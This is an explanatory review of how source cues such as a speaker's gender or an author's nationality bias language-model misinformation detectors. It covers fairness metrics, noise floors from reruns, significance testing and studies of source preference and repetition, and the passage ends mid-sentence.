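# Bias in language models that detect misinformation, and how far self-reflection and ensembles reduce it

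## How a language model judges a claim and where bias can enter

Misinformation detection is the task of deciding whether a claim or news article is true. Professional fact-checkers do it by hand, and researchers have tried for years to automate it. The usual tool is now a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. The model reads the claim and returns a *verdict*, usually true or false. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts any false or misleading information as misinformation, regardless of intent, so the task covers honest mistakes as well as fabricated stories.

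A detector is biased when its verdicts depend on something that has no bearing on the truth of the claim, such as the speaker's gender. When a detector labels a true claim false, the error is called a *false positive*. *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) cites earlier research in which false positives in model-written fact-checks lowered people's belief in true news. If a detector produces more false positives for one group of speakers, it discredits that group for no good reason.

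### One claim, step by step

In an invented example, a local news site with a foreign owner quotes a city councilwoman: "Traffic on the ring road fell by a fifth in the year after the tram line opened." The city's own counters recorded a fall of 16 percent. She is right that traffic fell but overstates by how much, and the claim would be just as accurate if a man had made it or a domestic company owned the site.

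A system first has to extract claims from the article. Some systems use a separate component to pick out the sentences that state facts and drop the rest. The article's wording can introduce bias at this step. If a journalist wrote that a councilwoman "boasted" of a fall in traffic, and the extracted claim keeps that verb, the model starts from a sentence that already casts doubt on what she said.

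A *source cue* is any information in the prompt about who made or published a claim. The tram claim has two, the word "councilwoman" and the name of the site. Prompts for fact-checking normally include such cues. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares systems that were all given the claim, its speaker and its date. Chalehchaleh and colleagues gave their models only a job title and a statement, and asked for one word, TRUE or FALSE. One of their examples is a false statement about what illegal immigration costs state taxpayers. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled it false when it came from an "Assembly Member", true from an "Assemblyman" and false again from an "Assemblywoman" (each verdict is the majority of five runs).

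If the system can look things up, the cue may also affect what evidence it finds. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, built a database of fact-check summaries and searched it with a query that joined the speaker's name to the claim. Including the name helps to find the right document, but it also means that the same claim can bring back different documents for different speakers. A search for the tram claim alone would probably find the traffic counts, while adding the councilwoman's name might bring up profiles of her and old quarrels in the council.

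The prompt then combines these inputs. DeVerna and colleagues told their models that the speaker's name was there "to assist you" but didn't say how. A model could use the name to identify the event the claim refers to, or to guess the verdict from the speaker's reputation, and the instruction allows both. The order of the evidence can also act as an irrelevant cue. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same model five times on each claim with the passages shuffled, partly to see how much the verdict changes when only the order does.

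In the last step, the model chooses a verdict from the labels it is given. DeVerna and colleagues used the six labels of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, which range from "true" to "pants on fire", and added "not enough information" for cases the model could not settle. On that scale, the tram claim would fall somewhere in the middle. A model that can only answer TRUE or FALSE has to choose one of them even for a 16 percent fall reported as "a fifth". In borderline cases like this, one would expect the small influence of a job title to decide the verdict.

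### Memory, search and teams of agents

A model without search answers from memory, using only what it learned in training. DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims and scored them by macro F1, an average over the six labels that reaches 1 when every label is right. The standard models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 from memory. Writing out reasoning before the answer helped little. The models that improved gained 0.06 on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 0.03. A model that answers from memory has little to judge by except the wording of the claim and the name attached to it, so source cues can influence its answer most in this set-up.

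Web search helped some models a great deal. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.76, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash, which almost never cited a web page, slipped from 0.32 to 0.27. When DeVerna and colleagues replaced web search with summaries from their own database, GPT-4o reached 0.90. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict, and GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46 percent of its answers. Much of the improvement therefore came from finding an existing fact-check, and none exists for the tram claim. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the absolute scores are out of date.

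More recent work still finds that evidence is the main limit on accuracy. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports that earlier systems that retrieve their own evidence get 54.2 to 72.8 percent of claims right, compared with more than 81.6 percent for systems given evidence collected by people. The paper's own system, which adds written guidance from fact-checkers at the news agency AFP, reached 76.9 percent with its best model.

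When a model uses search, bias can come from the pages it reads as well as from how it treats the speaker. The GPT models in DeVerna and colleagues' test mostly cited outlets with high reliability ratings and a left-leaning audience. The experiment could not show whether this was due to the model, the search engine behind it, or a correlation between accuracy and political leaning among the outlets.

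The third set-up uses *agents*, which are language models that have a role, and often a memory, and that act or converse with other models. The simplest version is a single agent that chooses its own tools. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent with four tools (web search, two searches of scholarly papers, and a way to run code), which works for up to eight rounds before it returns a verdict with a confidence level. Larger systems divide the work among several agents. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), one agent extracts the claims, another gathers passages, a third compares the claims with the passages, and a fourth writes the report. A more elaborate version splits compound claims into parts and has a jury of agents with different personas judge each part.

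Splitting the work among several agents gives a cue more places to bias the judgment. If the agent that extracts the tram claim passes it on as "a councilwoman alleges, on a foreign-owned site, that traffic fell", every later agent reads that wording and may never return to the article. Wei and colleagues warn that biased intermediate conclusions can spread through a team in this way. Pavlíček and colleagues' Tribunal procedure partly guards against this. Two agents propose quotations for and against the claim, and an auditor judges each quotation without knowing which agent proposed it or which side it was meant to support. This keeps the other agents' opinions from influencing the auditor, but the auditor still reads the claim in its context, so the speaker's identity can still affect its judgment.

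### When the source counts as evidence

A detector still needs to consider the source of some claims, because they have no definite meaning without it. One statement in the dataset of Chalehchaleh and colleagues reads "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled", and no one can check it without knowing who said it.

A publisher's record is also evidence. The AFP guidance that Chen and colleagues turned into instructions for their agents includes steps for assessing whether a source is credible and whether two sources are independent. Suppose one site's past reports proved true nine times in ten and another's five times in ten. If both publish a new claim and nothing else is known, the odds that it is true are 9 to 1 for the first site and 1 to 1 for the second. A document that is fifty times more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false raises those odds to 450 to 1 and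 50 to 1, or probabilities of about 99.8 and 98.0 percent. The difference in the sites' records mattered by forty percentage points without the document and matters by less than two with it. So a detector that relies heavily on the publisher when it also has the traffic counts is misusing a legitimate cue.

A detector uses the source unfairly when it substitutes nationality or gender for evidence. The councilwoman's gender and the site owner's nationality don't show whether what she has said or the site has published was accurate. In practice, fair and unfair uses can be hard to distinguish. A careful fact-checker would consider whether a government controls a newsroom and dictates how it covers that government, because this affects the outlet's independence. But a detector that treats an outlet's country as evidence of government control will mark down independent reporters along with official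 ones.

A speaker's gender can also carry statistical information, in a narrow sense. In the data of Chalehchaleh and colleagues, 57.3 percent of the statements by speakers with female-worded job titles, such as "chairwoman", were false, compared with 43.8 percent for male-worded titles. A program could use this difference to reduce its errors on that dataset. But the first group holds just 110 statements, all of which PolitiFact chose to check, so they are not a random sample of what women in office say. The pattern may well disappear in the next dataset. Using even a stable pattern would be a moral problem, because it would judge a speaker by other women's records, which she can't improve as she can her own.

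Researchers can test for bias by keeping the claim and the evidence fixed, changing only the gender or nationality in the prompt, and checking whether the model's verdict changes. Two prompts that differ in a single cue form a *counterfactual pair*, and much of the research on bias in misinformation detection consists of testing models on many such pairs.

### Implicit bias

*Explicit bias* is prejudice stated openly, such as a detector writing "women exaggerate, so this is false." Developers train their models to avoid such sentences and have largely succeeded. *Implicit bias* is a stereotype that shows in a model's decisions even though the model does not state it and may reject it when asked.

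The term "implicit bias" comes from psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers but distrusts feedback from female colleagues or hires men over equally qualified women. An influential early definition held that people like Frank cannot correctly identify the source of their reactions by introspection, but later findings have challenged the idea that people are unaware of their biases. We can call a language model implicitly biased without settling this dispute, if its decisions follow a stereotype that its statements contradict.

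*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed a gap between the stated views and the choices of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed that women are bad at managing people. But when asked to write short profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and decide which of them should lead a workshop on management and which a workshop on weddings, it tended to give Ben the management workshop.

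One explanation is that models learn which words occur together. If "career" appears near men's names more often than near women's, a model can associate careers with men whatever it has learned to say about equality. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, measured such associations by asking models to sort words between two groups, such as matching career and family words to a man's or a woman's name. Their score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no stereotype. Across fifteen stereotypes, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 without reasoning before answering and 0.18 with it, while Llama 3.3 averaged 0.46 in both cases. None of these tests involved judging whether a claim is true, so they make implicit bias in misinformation detectors plausible but don't demonstrate it.

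Implicit bias in a detector cannot be seen in any single verdict. The model may label the tram claim false and correctly explain that 16 percent is less than a fifth, yet it might have accepted the same figure from a councilman. Only comparing the two cases would reveal the bias, and only if the difference is more than random variation between runs.

### Four remedies and two meanings of "ensemble"

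*Self-reflection* means prompting a model to criticise its own answer and then revise it. In *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, Borah and Mihalcea (2024) had agents assign tasks to male and female characters. They gave the agents a definition of implicit bias and asked them to look for it in their own first assignments.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on examples selected for a purpose. Unlike self-reflection, it changes the model's parameters. For fine-tuning, Borah and Mihalcea used task assignments with and without gender stereotypes, each with a written explanation of why it was or was not biased.

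In *voting*, several models or several runs of one model each give a verdict, and the final verdict is the majority or average. Pavlíček and colleagues took the majority of their five shuffled runs and counted a tie as "not enough information".

In a *debate*, agents argue about the claim and respond to each other before a judge, or the group itself, decides on a verdict. In *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025), one team must defend the claim and another must attack it. A panel of judge agents scores both teams on five criteria, including the reliability of their sources.

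The word "ensemble" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Usually it refers to several models working on one question. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) sorts such systems by whether they pick the most suitable model before it answers, merge partial outputs while the models answer, or combine the finished answers. A *voting ensemble* belongs to the last group. Borah and Mihalcea use the word for fine-tuned agents that also reflect on their answers. That arrangement involves no voting, so *combined treatment* is a clearer name for it. Their result that the "ensemble" reduced bias most is therefore not evidence that voting reduces bias. A vote can correct an error only if enough of the voters do not share it, and fine-tuning followed by reflection does not depend on this condition.

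## Measuring bias and separating it from random variation

Whether self-reflection or voting reduces bias depends on how researchers measure bias. A single counterfactual pair is weak evidence of bias, because a model may give a different verdict when the same prompt is run again. Researchers therefore collect verdicts on hundreds or thousands of pairs and summarise them as rates. Some of these rates overlap, and all of them reflect random variation as well as bias.

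### The measures on ten invented claims

In this invented example, a model judges each of ten claims under three versions of the speaker's job title: gender-neutral, male and female.

| Claim | Truth | No gender | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | true | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | true | false |
| 4 | true | false | false | false |
| 5 | true | false | true | true |
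| 6 | false | false | false | false |
| 7 | false | false | false | false |
| 8 | false | true | true | false |
| 9 | false | false | false | true |
| 10 | false | true | true | true |

Let *a* be the number of claims that the model labels false only for the woman, *b* the number that it labels false only for the man, and *N* the total number of claims. Here *a* is 3 (claims 2, 3 and 8), *b* is 1 (claim 9) and *N* is 10. A verdict of "false" counts as positive, as in the gender study by Chalehchaleh and colleagues, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of false claims that the model labels false, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of true claims that it labels false.

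| Measure | Formula | Man against woman |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | (*a* + *b*) / *N* | 40% |
| Directional flip rates | *a* / *N* and *b* / *N* | 30% and 10% |
| Demographic parity gap | share labelled false (woman) − share labelled false (man) | 60% − 40% = 20 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | TPR (woman) − TPR (man) | 60% − 60% = 0 |
| Equalized odds gap | the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, ignoring signs | FPR: 60% − 20% = 40 points |

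The parity gap always equals the difference between the two directional flip rates, which here is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. If the model labels *a* of *N* claims false only for the woman, *b* only for the man and *c* for both, the woman's share of false labels is (*a* + *c*) / *N* and the man's is (*b* + *c*) / *N*. These differ by (*a* − *b*) / *N*, so a study that reports both a parity gap and an imbalance between flip directions has reported the same finding twice.

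This detector's worst fault is that it disbelieves honest women three times as often as honest men, yet its equal opportunity measure is zero because "positive" here means "labelled false". With that definition, the formula compares how well the model catches false claims and ignores the true ones. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) used "positive" for the outcome people want, such as getting a loan, and required that everyone who would repay should have the same chance of one. A fact-checking study that kept the original idea would compare the share of true claims that the model accepts, which is 80 percent for men and 40 percent for women.

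Chalehchaleh and colleagues also report a Gender-Cue Sensitivity Index, the share of claims on which the three verdicts do not all agree. In the example, this happens on claims 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, so the index is 50 percent. That is half the sum of the pairwise flip rates, which are 20 percent (no gender and man), 40 percent (no gender and woman) and 40 percent (man and woman). With only two possible labels, the index always equals half this sum, because three verdicts that do not all agree must split two to one. Two of the three pairs then differ, so the claim counts twice in the sum. For Llama-3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the published pairwise rates were 23.1, 23.6 and 23.6 percent, and half their sum matches the reported index of 35.13 percent up to rounding. The index therefore adds no independent evidence to the flip rates, though it sounds more alarming because it is higher.

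All these formulas need verdicts on claims. Borah and Mihalcea, whose agents decide who gets which task, had to use a different score.

### When one group makes more false claims

A counterfactual pair attributes the same claims to both speakers. Both groups then have the same share of false claims, so a parity gap can't come from differences in what the speakers said. It can when the data record what men and women actually said. In the dataset of Chalehchaleh and colleagues, the share of false statements was 13.5 points higher under female-worded titles than under male-worded ones, so even a detector that made no mistakes would have a parity gap of 13.5 points. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity in general because it rules out even a perfect predictor when true outcomes differ between groups. An imperfect detector that treats both groups alike, catching 80 percent of false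 claims and wrongly rejecting 10 percent of true ones, would still have a parity gap of about 9 points on this dataset.

Parity can also hold when the detector is unfair. Suppose half the claims in each group are false, and the detector labels all the men's claims correctly but labels the women's claims true or false at random, with equal probability. On average, it labels half of each group's claims false, so parity holds.

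Comparing error rates solves both problems if someone has established whether each claim is true. But one group's true claims may be harder to verify. If the councilwomen in a dataset talked mostly about the cost of future projects and the councilmen about past votes, a detector that never saw the speaker's gender could still make more mistakes about the women. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests using only the truth, the verdict and the group cannot always distinguish a fair cause of such a difference from an unfair one. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the cue.

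Flip rates can also miss bias. A detector whose verdicts don't change with job titles, but which is more likely to flag claims about the subjects women raise most often, would have a flip rate of zero and still discredit more honest women than men. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which uses models to simulate how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, warns for a similar reason that low flip rates do not guarantee fairness. It adds that flips do not always come from stereotypes.

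### How often a model disagrees with itself

Suppose a model labels a claim false with probability *p*, whatever the speaker's gender. Two independent runs disagree if one labels the claim false and the other labels it true. This can happen in either order, each with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected flip rate of this unbiased model is 2*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.13, the rate is 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.226, or about 23 percent.

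Chalehchaleh and colleagues found a flip rate of 23.6 percent between male and female titles for Llama-3.2 3B, their least stable model. An equally erratic model with no gender bias could have produced nearly the same rate. The sensitivity index also has a *noise floor*, the value expected from random variation alone, which is one and a half times that of the flip rate. With *p* = 0.13, the index's floor is 34 percent, close to the 35 percent they reported.

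In a real model, *p* varies from claim to claim. The model judges some claims the same way every time and others inconsistently, so its noise floor is the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*) over all claims. A floor of 23 percent could also come from a model that answers at random, with equal odds, on 46 percent of claims and consistently on the rest. The share of claims a model labels "false" isn't enough to calculate the floor. If that share is 40 percent, the floor is zero when the model labels the same claims false every time, and 48 percent when it picks them at random on each run. Measuring the floor therefore requires running identical prompts again and counting how often the answers change.

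In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured random variation in medical agents. They ran six models up to ten times on the same sixteen invented patient cases and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care. The share of run pairs that disagreed, or the instability floor, ranged from 2.5 percent for Qwen3 4B to 23.7 percent for Phi-3 Mini, a model of about the same size. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 8.7 percent, but its floor was 2.2 percent for intensive care and 17.9 percent for whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, a question for which the prompt gave no criteria. A floor measured on one model or one kind of decision evidently does not reliably predict the floor for another.

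None of those decisions was about whether a claim is true. For fact-checking, *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresented a scientific study, and ran every prompt three times. GPT-5 returned the same verdict all three times for 71 to 95 percent of the claims, depending on the prompt and the evidence. When three runs do not all agree, at least two of the three pairs of runs differ. Counting pairs as for the sensitivity index, 71 percent consistency therefore implies a noise floor of at least 19 percent, which is two-thirds of the remaining 29 percent. A model with a low noise floor can still be inaccurate. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict in all three runs for every claim, but it identified only 45 percent of the claims as incorrect.

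Temperature controls how freely a model varies its choice of words, and researchers often set it to zero to try to remove the randomness. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that this ended all disagreement between repeated runs for three of the four models they ran on their own computer. On a commercial server, runs of gpt-oss-20b still disagreed in 22 of 960 comparisons. Such servers process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences that depend on the other requests can change a close decision. Verdicts in misinformation detection also vary at temperature zero. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) reran DeepSeek-V3.2 at that setting on 249 real articles it had wrongly labelled fake, and 94 got a different verdict.

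A temperature of zero can also exaggerate a bias. Suppose a woman's title raises the probability of "false" from 0.49 to 0.51. A detector that samples its answers will answer "false" only slightly more often, but at temperature zero the verdict will flip every time. A test should therefore use the settings the detector will use in practice.

### Choosing the baseline

A flip rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for reruns of identical prompts. Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran each prompt five times with different random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation of each measure, but they didn't report this baseline. The standard deviation can't replace it, because a small one shows that the flip rate is precise but doesn't show what caused the flips. With their 8,243 claims, a flip rate of 23 percent caused entirely by noise would vary by only about half a percentage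 point from run to run. They could have calculated the baseline without extra runs, since five runs contain ten pairs of identical prompts for every claim.

The baseline must also use seeds in the same way as the comparison. A seed is a number that fixes a model's random choices, so two similar prompts with the same seed tend to get similar answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared decisions on patients who differed only in race and sex. When Google's Gemma 3 12B received identical prompts with different seeds, its decision on strong opioids differed in 17.9 percent of pairs. When the patient's stated identity changed as well, the decision differed slightly more often, in 19.3 percent of pairs. With the same seed, changing the identity altered the decision in 5.7 percent of pairs. Comparing that figure with the 17.9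 percent baseline would wrongly suggest that changing the patient made the model more consistent.

Comparing a changed prompt with a matching rerun doesn't rule out an effect of wording, because changing "councilman" to "councilwoman" changes the wording as well as the gender. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 percent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer on 14.1 percent. In another experiment, they changed the gender or the style of patients' messages and compared the effects with those of rerunning and paraphrasing the messages. Fourteen of the 24 effects exceeded the variation between reruns, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when compared with the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase has to change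 about as many words as the gender or style edit does, because in two of their three tasks, answers changed more often as they altered more of the text.

This standard is demanding and can be too strict. A paraphrase may slightly change the meaning, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and the baseline then includes flips that it shouldn't. The standard also covers only part of fairness, because it counts flips without considering their direction. Even if paraphrases flip as many verdicts as a change of gender, so that the model isn't unusually sensitive to gender, women are still worse off if the gender flips mostly go against them while the paraphrase flips go both ways.

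Some detectors write an explanation along with their verdict, and two explanations almost always differ somewhere, even without bias. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks whether responses for two groups differ more from each other than responses within one group do. This is the same idea as a rerun baseline, but the paper's statistical test probably overstates the certainty of its results because it treats each pair of responses as a separate observation. Ten responses per group give 190 pairs, all drawn from the same 20 texts.

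### Testing the direction

A model can be biased even if its flip rate is near the noise floor. Suppose a model labels a claim false with probability 0.30 for a man and 0.40 for a woman. The floors for the two prompts are 42 and 48 percent, which average 45 percent. The expected flip rate between the prompts is 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60, or 46 percent. Bellibatlu and colleagues derived the general rule that the flip rate equals the average of the two floors plus the square of the difference in probability. A ten-point bias therefore adds only one point to the flip rate, an increase few studies could detect.

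The directional flip rates preserve the whole effect. In this example, the verdict is false only for the woman in 28 percent of pairs and only for the man in 18 percent, a difference of the full ten points. This is why researchers distinguish *instability*, meaning flips that favour no group, from *directional bias*, meaning flips that go against one group more often than the other.

The exact McNemar test checks whether an imbalance could be due to chance. It counts only the pairs that disagree and treats each as a coin toss, because without bias a flip is equally likely to go either way. The ten invented claims produced three flips against the woman and one against the man. Four coin tosses come out at least that uneven 62.5 percent of the time, so the 20-point parity gap is no evidence of bias. If a hundred claims produced flips in the same proportions, 30 against the woman and 10 against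 the man, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about twice in a thousand tries.

A test of direction can still miss biases that cancel out. If a detector is more likely to label claims as misinformation when they come from women talking about defence or men talking about childcare, the flips may balance overall. Finding such a pattern requires testing each topic separately or running each claim repeatedly.

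### Many tests and small effects

Running a separate test for every subject, model and pair of groups can produce many false positives. At the usual threshold, each test has up to a 5 percent chance of a positive result when there is no real effect. Young and Matthews found 25 positive results in 1,386 comparisons, while chance alone could have produced as many as 69 on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with twelve tests the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) must be below about 0.004. The Holm method, used by Chalehchaleh and colleagues and by Young and Matthews, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with the full Bonferroni threshold, the next smallest with the threshold for one test fewer, and so on until one fails. Both methods limit the chance of even one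 false alarm. Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient, since it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

Which tests are grouped together when correcting for multiple comparisons can determine whether a difference counts as significant. When Young and Matthews corrected separately within each group of seven comparisons, six differences remained significant, all in favour of Black patients. None remained significant when they controlled the false discovery rate over all 1,386 comparisons.

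A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter, because with enough claims even a trivial difference becomes significant. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender flipped 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, which was highly significant but would make almost no practical difference. Studies therefore also report an effect size, such as Cohen's *d*, which is the average difference divided by its standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, though Chalehchaleh and colleagues treat even 0.1 as practically meaningful. The ten invented claims have a *d* of about 0.3, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance with so few claims, so an effect size also needs a significance test.

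Random variation can also cause a fairly large study of an unstable model to miss a real bias of a few points, so a negative result does not rule out bias. Young and Matthews report the smallest difference that each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. For a detector with a flip rate of 23 percent, this is a parity gap of about 4 points with 1,000 claims and 1.5 points with 8,243.

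A study can rule out meaningful bias only if the whole plausible range for the difference is too small to matter. Young and Matthews could do this for pain ratings on 50 cases written by clinicians, where 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Their smaller study of six cases found no significant differences in opioid decisions, but it could not exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points.

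## How the named source changes a model's judgment

Some source cues change a model's judgment far more than random variation could. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) demonstrated this with an author's nationality. The study tested OpenAI's o3-mini, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and the French model Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 disputed topics, such as vaccination mandates, climate policy and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800. All four models then rated every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings.

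In one condition, the prompt gave no author. In the others, it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. Most of these attributions were deliberately false. The models rated how much they agreed with each opinion from 0 to 1, and did not give true-or-false verdicts. Verdicts on factual claims may depend less on the author, because a model can check such claims against evidence.

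### The same statement from different authors

When the prompt hid the author, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of a writing model with a rating model. The researchers had asked each model for "the right position to hold", which invites moderate statements and so favours high agreement. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release on the peer-reviewed version published in *Science Advances* in November 2025, reports agreement above 90 percent on all topics. In the preprint, however, DeepSeek's average agreement on Taiwan's sovereignty was 92 percent with its own statements and only 56 percent with Grok 2's.

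Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered the ratings all four models gave. DeepSeek's ratings fell most, by 6.2 percentage points on average. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), DeepSeek's ratings fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. The politics topics made up an eighth of the statements, so they account for about half of DeepSeek's overall drop.

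Even within politics, the effect varied greatly. DeepSeek's ratings fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.2 on Gaza, which implies a fall of about 51 points on Taiwan. In one example, DeepSeek rated a statement written by Grok 2 in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent state. The rating was 85 percent when the statement was attributed to "a person" and zero when it was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek's explanation for the 85 percent was about the quality of the argument, while its explanation for the zero was that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle, on the assumption that a Chinese author would support that principle.

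The bias was not always against Chinese authors. On Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with them and 1.5 points less with Americans, and Mistral showed the same pattern. On environmental topics, there was no visible bias against Chinese authors. On healthcare, statements attributed to Americans scored lower. Grok 2 gave a statement supporting universal, publicly funded healthcare 95 percent agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and zero when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", on the grounds that it did not fit the American system.

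Germani and Spitale suggest that the models associate people with their government's position and rate statements lower when they don't fit it. The healthcare example supports this explanation, since bias against China could not have produced it. If this explanation is right, the ratings depend on how typical the author is, when they should depend on the statement. Someone who contradicts their own government may well have something to lose by it, which is, if anything, a reason to take them more seriously.

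The low ratings could also be a reaction to an implausible prompt. A model might correctly doubt that a Chinese author wrote the statement, or it might read the label as a request to judge from an official Chinese viewpoint. DeepSeek's treatment of its own name is compatible with the second explanation. It rated one statement supporting Taiwanese independence 50 percent when no author was named, but rated a very similar one zero when the prompt said DeepSeek had written it. Germani and Spitale also suggest that developers may have rewarded answers in line with official positions during training. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

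Each model rated each statement only once per condition, so the data don't show how much ratings would vary if the same prompt were repeated. Random variation goes in both directions and mostly cancels out in an average over hundreds of statements, so it can't explain a fall of 24 points. The smallest effects are less certain. For example, three of the four models rated statements 0.3 to 0.9 points lower when the prompt attributed them to another language model. The significance tests also treated the 50 statements that a model wrote on one topic as independent, though they probably resemble each other.

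The study did not test any remedies. In advice published by the German science news service idw, the researchers recommend running prompts with and without the source, scoring texts against a fixed list of criteria, and having a person review the result.

### Choosing between conflicting sources

Agreement ratings depend on a model's view of the topic as well as on the source. To remove the influence of prior knowledge, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented both the facts and the sources. For 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, they wrote pairs of tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. This produced 7,440 conflicts in which both answers were equally plausible. The model saw both tables and had to choose answer A or B.

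They tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Open weights allowed them to read off the exact probability of each answer. Their measure, called source preference, compares the same conflict with and without sources:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model chooses table A with probability 0.48 when neither table has a named source. If naming a civil registry as the source of table A and a social media account as the source of table B raises that probability to 0.68, the model's preference for the registry on this pair is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model already had for one of the two dates. Schuster and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

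All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, government agencies came first overall, newspapers second, and individuals (named people and social media users) last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

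Government tables were no more accurate than the others in this experiment, so the models must have learned the ranking in training. That ranking is a sensible default for a date of birth but risky for a claim about the government's own conduct. Schuster and colleagues point out that interest groups can capture institutions, and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official account.

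Gender and age had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women over men and older people over younger ones. Human readers in earlier studies tended to find men more credible, so the models did not simply copy human prejudice. These weak average effects come from choices between invented facts, and the effects could be larger when a model judges real claims about contested subjects.

The models' stated preferences often differed from their choices. Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's choices but stronger, and in another 38 it was reversed. A developer therefore can't find out how a detector treats sources by asking it.

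Nothing in the tables showed which value was right, so the best response would have been that the question has no answer. Schuster and colleagues added this option in a further test. Seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 5 percent, with or without sources. Only Qwen2.5 14B and 32B ever gave it more than 50 percent.

### Repetition

The preference for institutions proved easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against tables from social media, in three arrangements:

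| Social media side | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| The same account's table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 points |

In the first two arrangements, every model switched to the social media version. Showing one account's table twice had almost the same effect as adding a second account, even though repetition adds no evidence. Naming both accounts above a single table, which does add a source, had little effect. The models evidently responded to how often the text appeared and largely ignored how many sources it had.

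A careful fact-checker would do the opposite. If one report makes a claim twice as likely to be true as false, a second, independent report of the same quality raises the odds to 4 to 1, but a copy of the first report leaves them at 2 to 1. Search results often contain copies, because websites republish each other's articles and people spreading a false claim can post it as many times as they like. If four sites copied a false report that traffic rose after the tram line opened, a detector with this weakness might accept the report over the city's traffic counts.

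People are also more likely to believe a claim after hearing it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The models may have learned a similar tendency from human writing, but the experiment does not show where it comes from.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. These instructions weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

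Their other remedy was fine-tuning, which they tried on Gemma-3 4B, one of the smallest models. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher had answered it without the repetition. Training minimised the quantity

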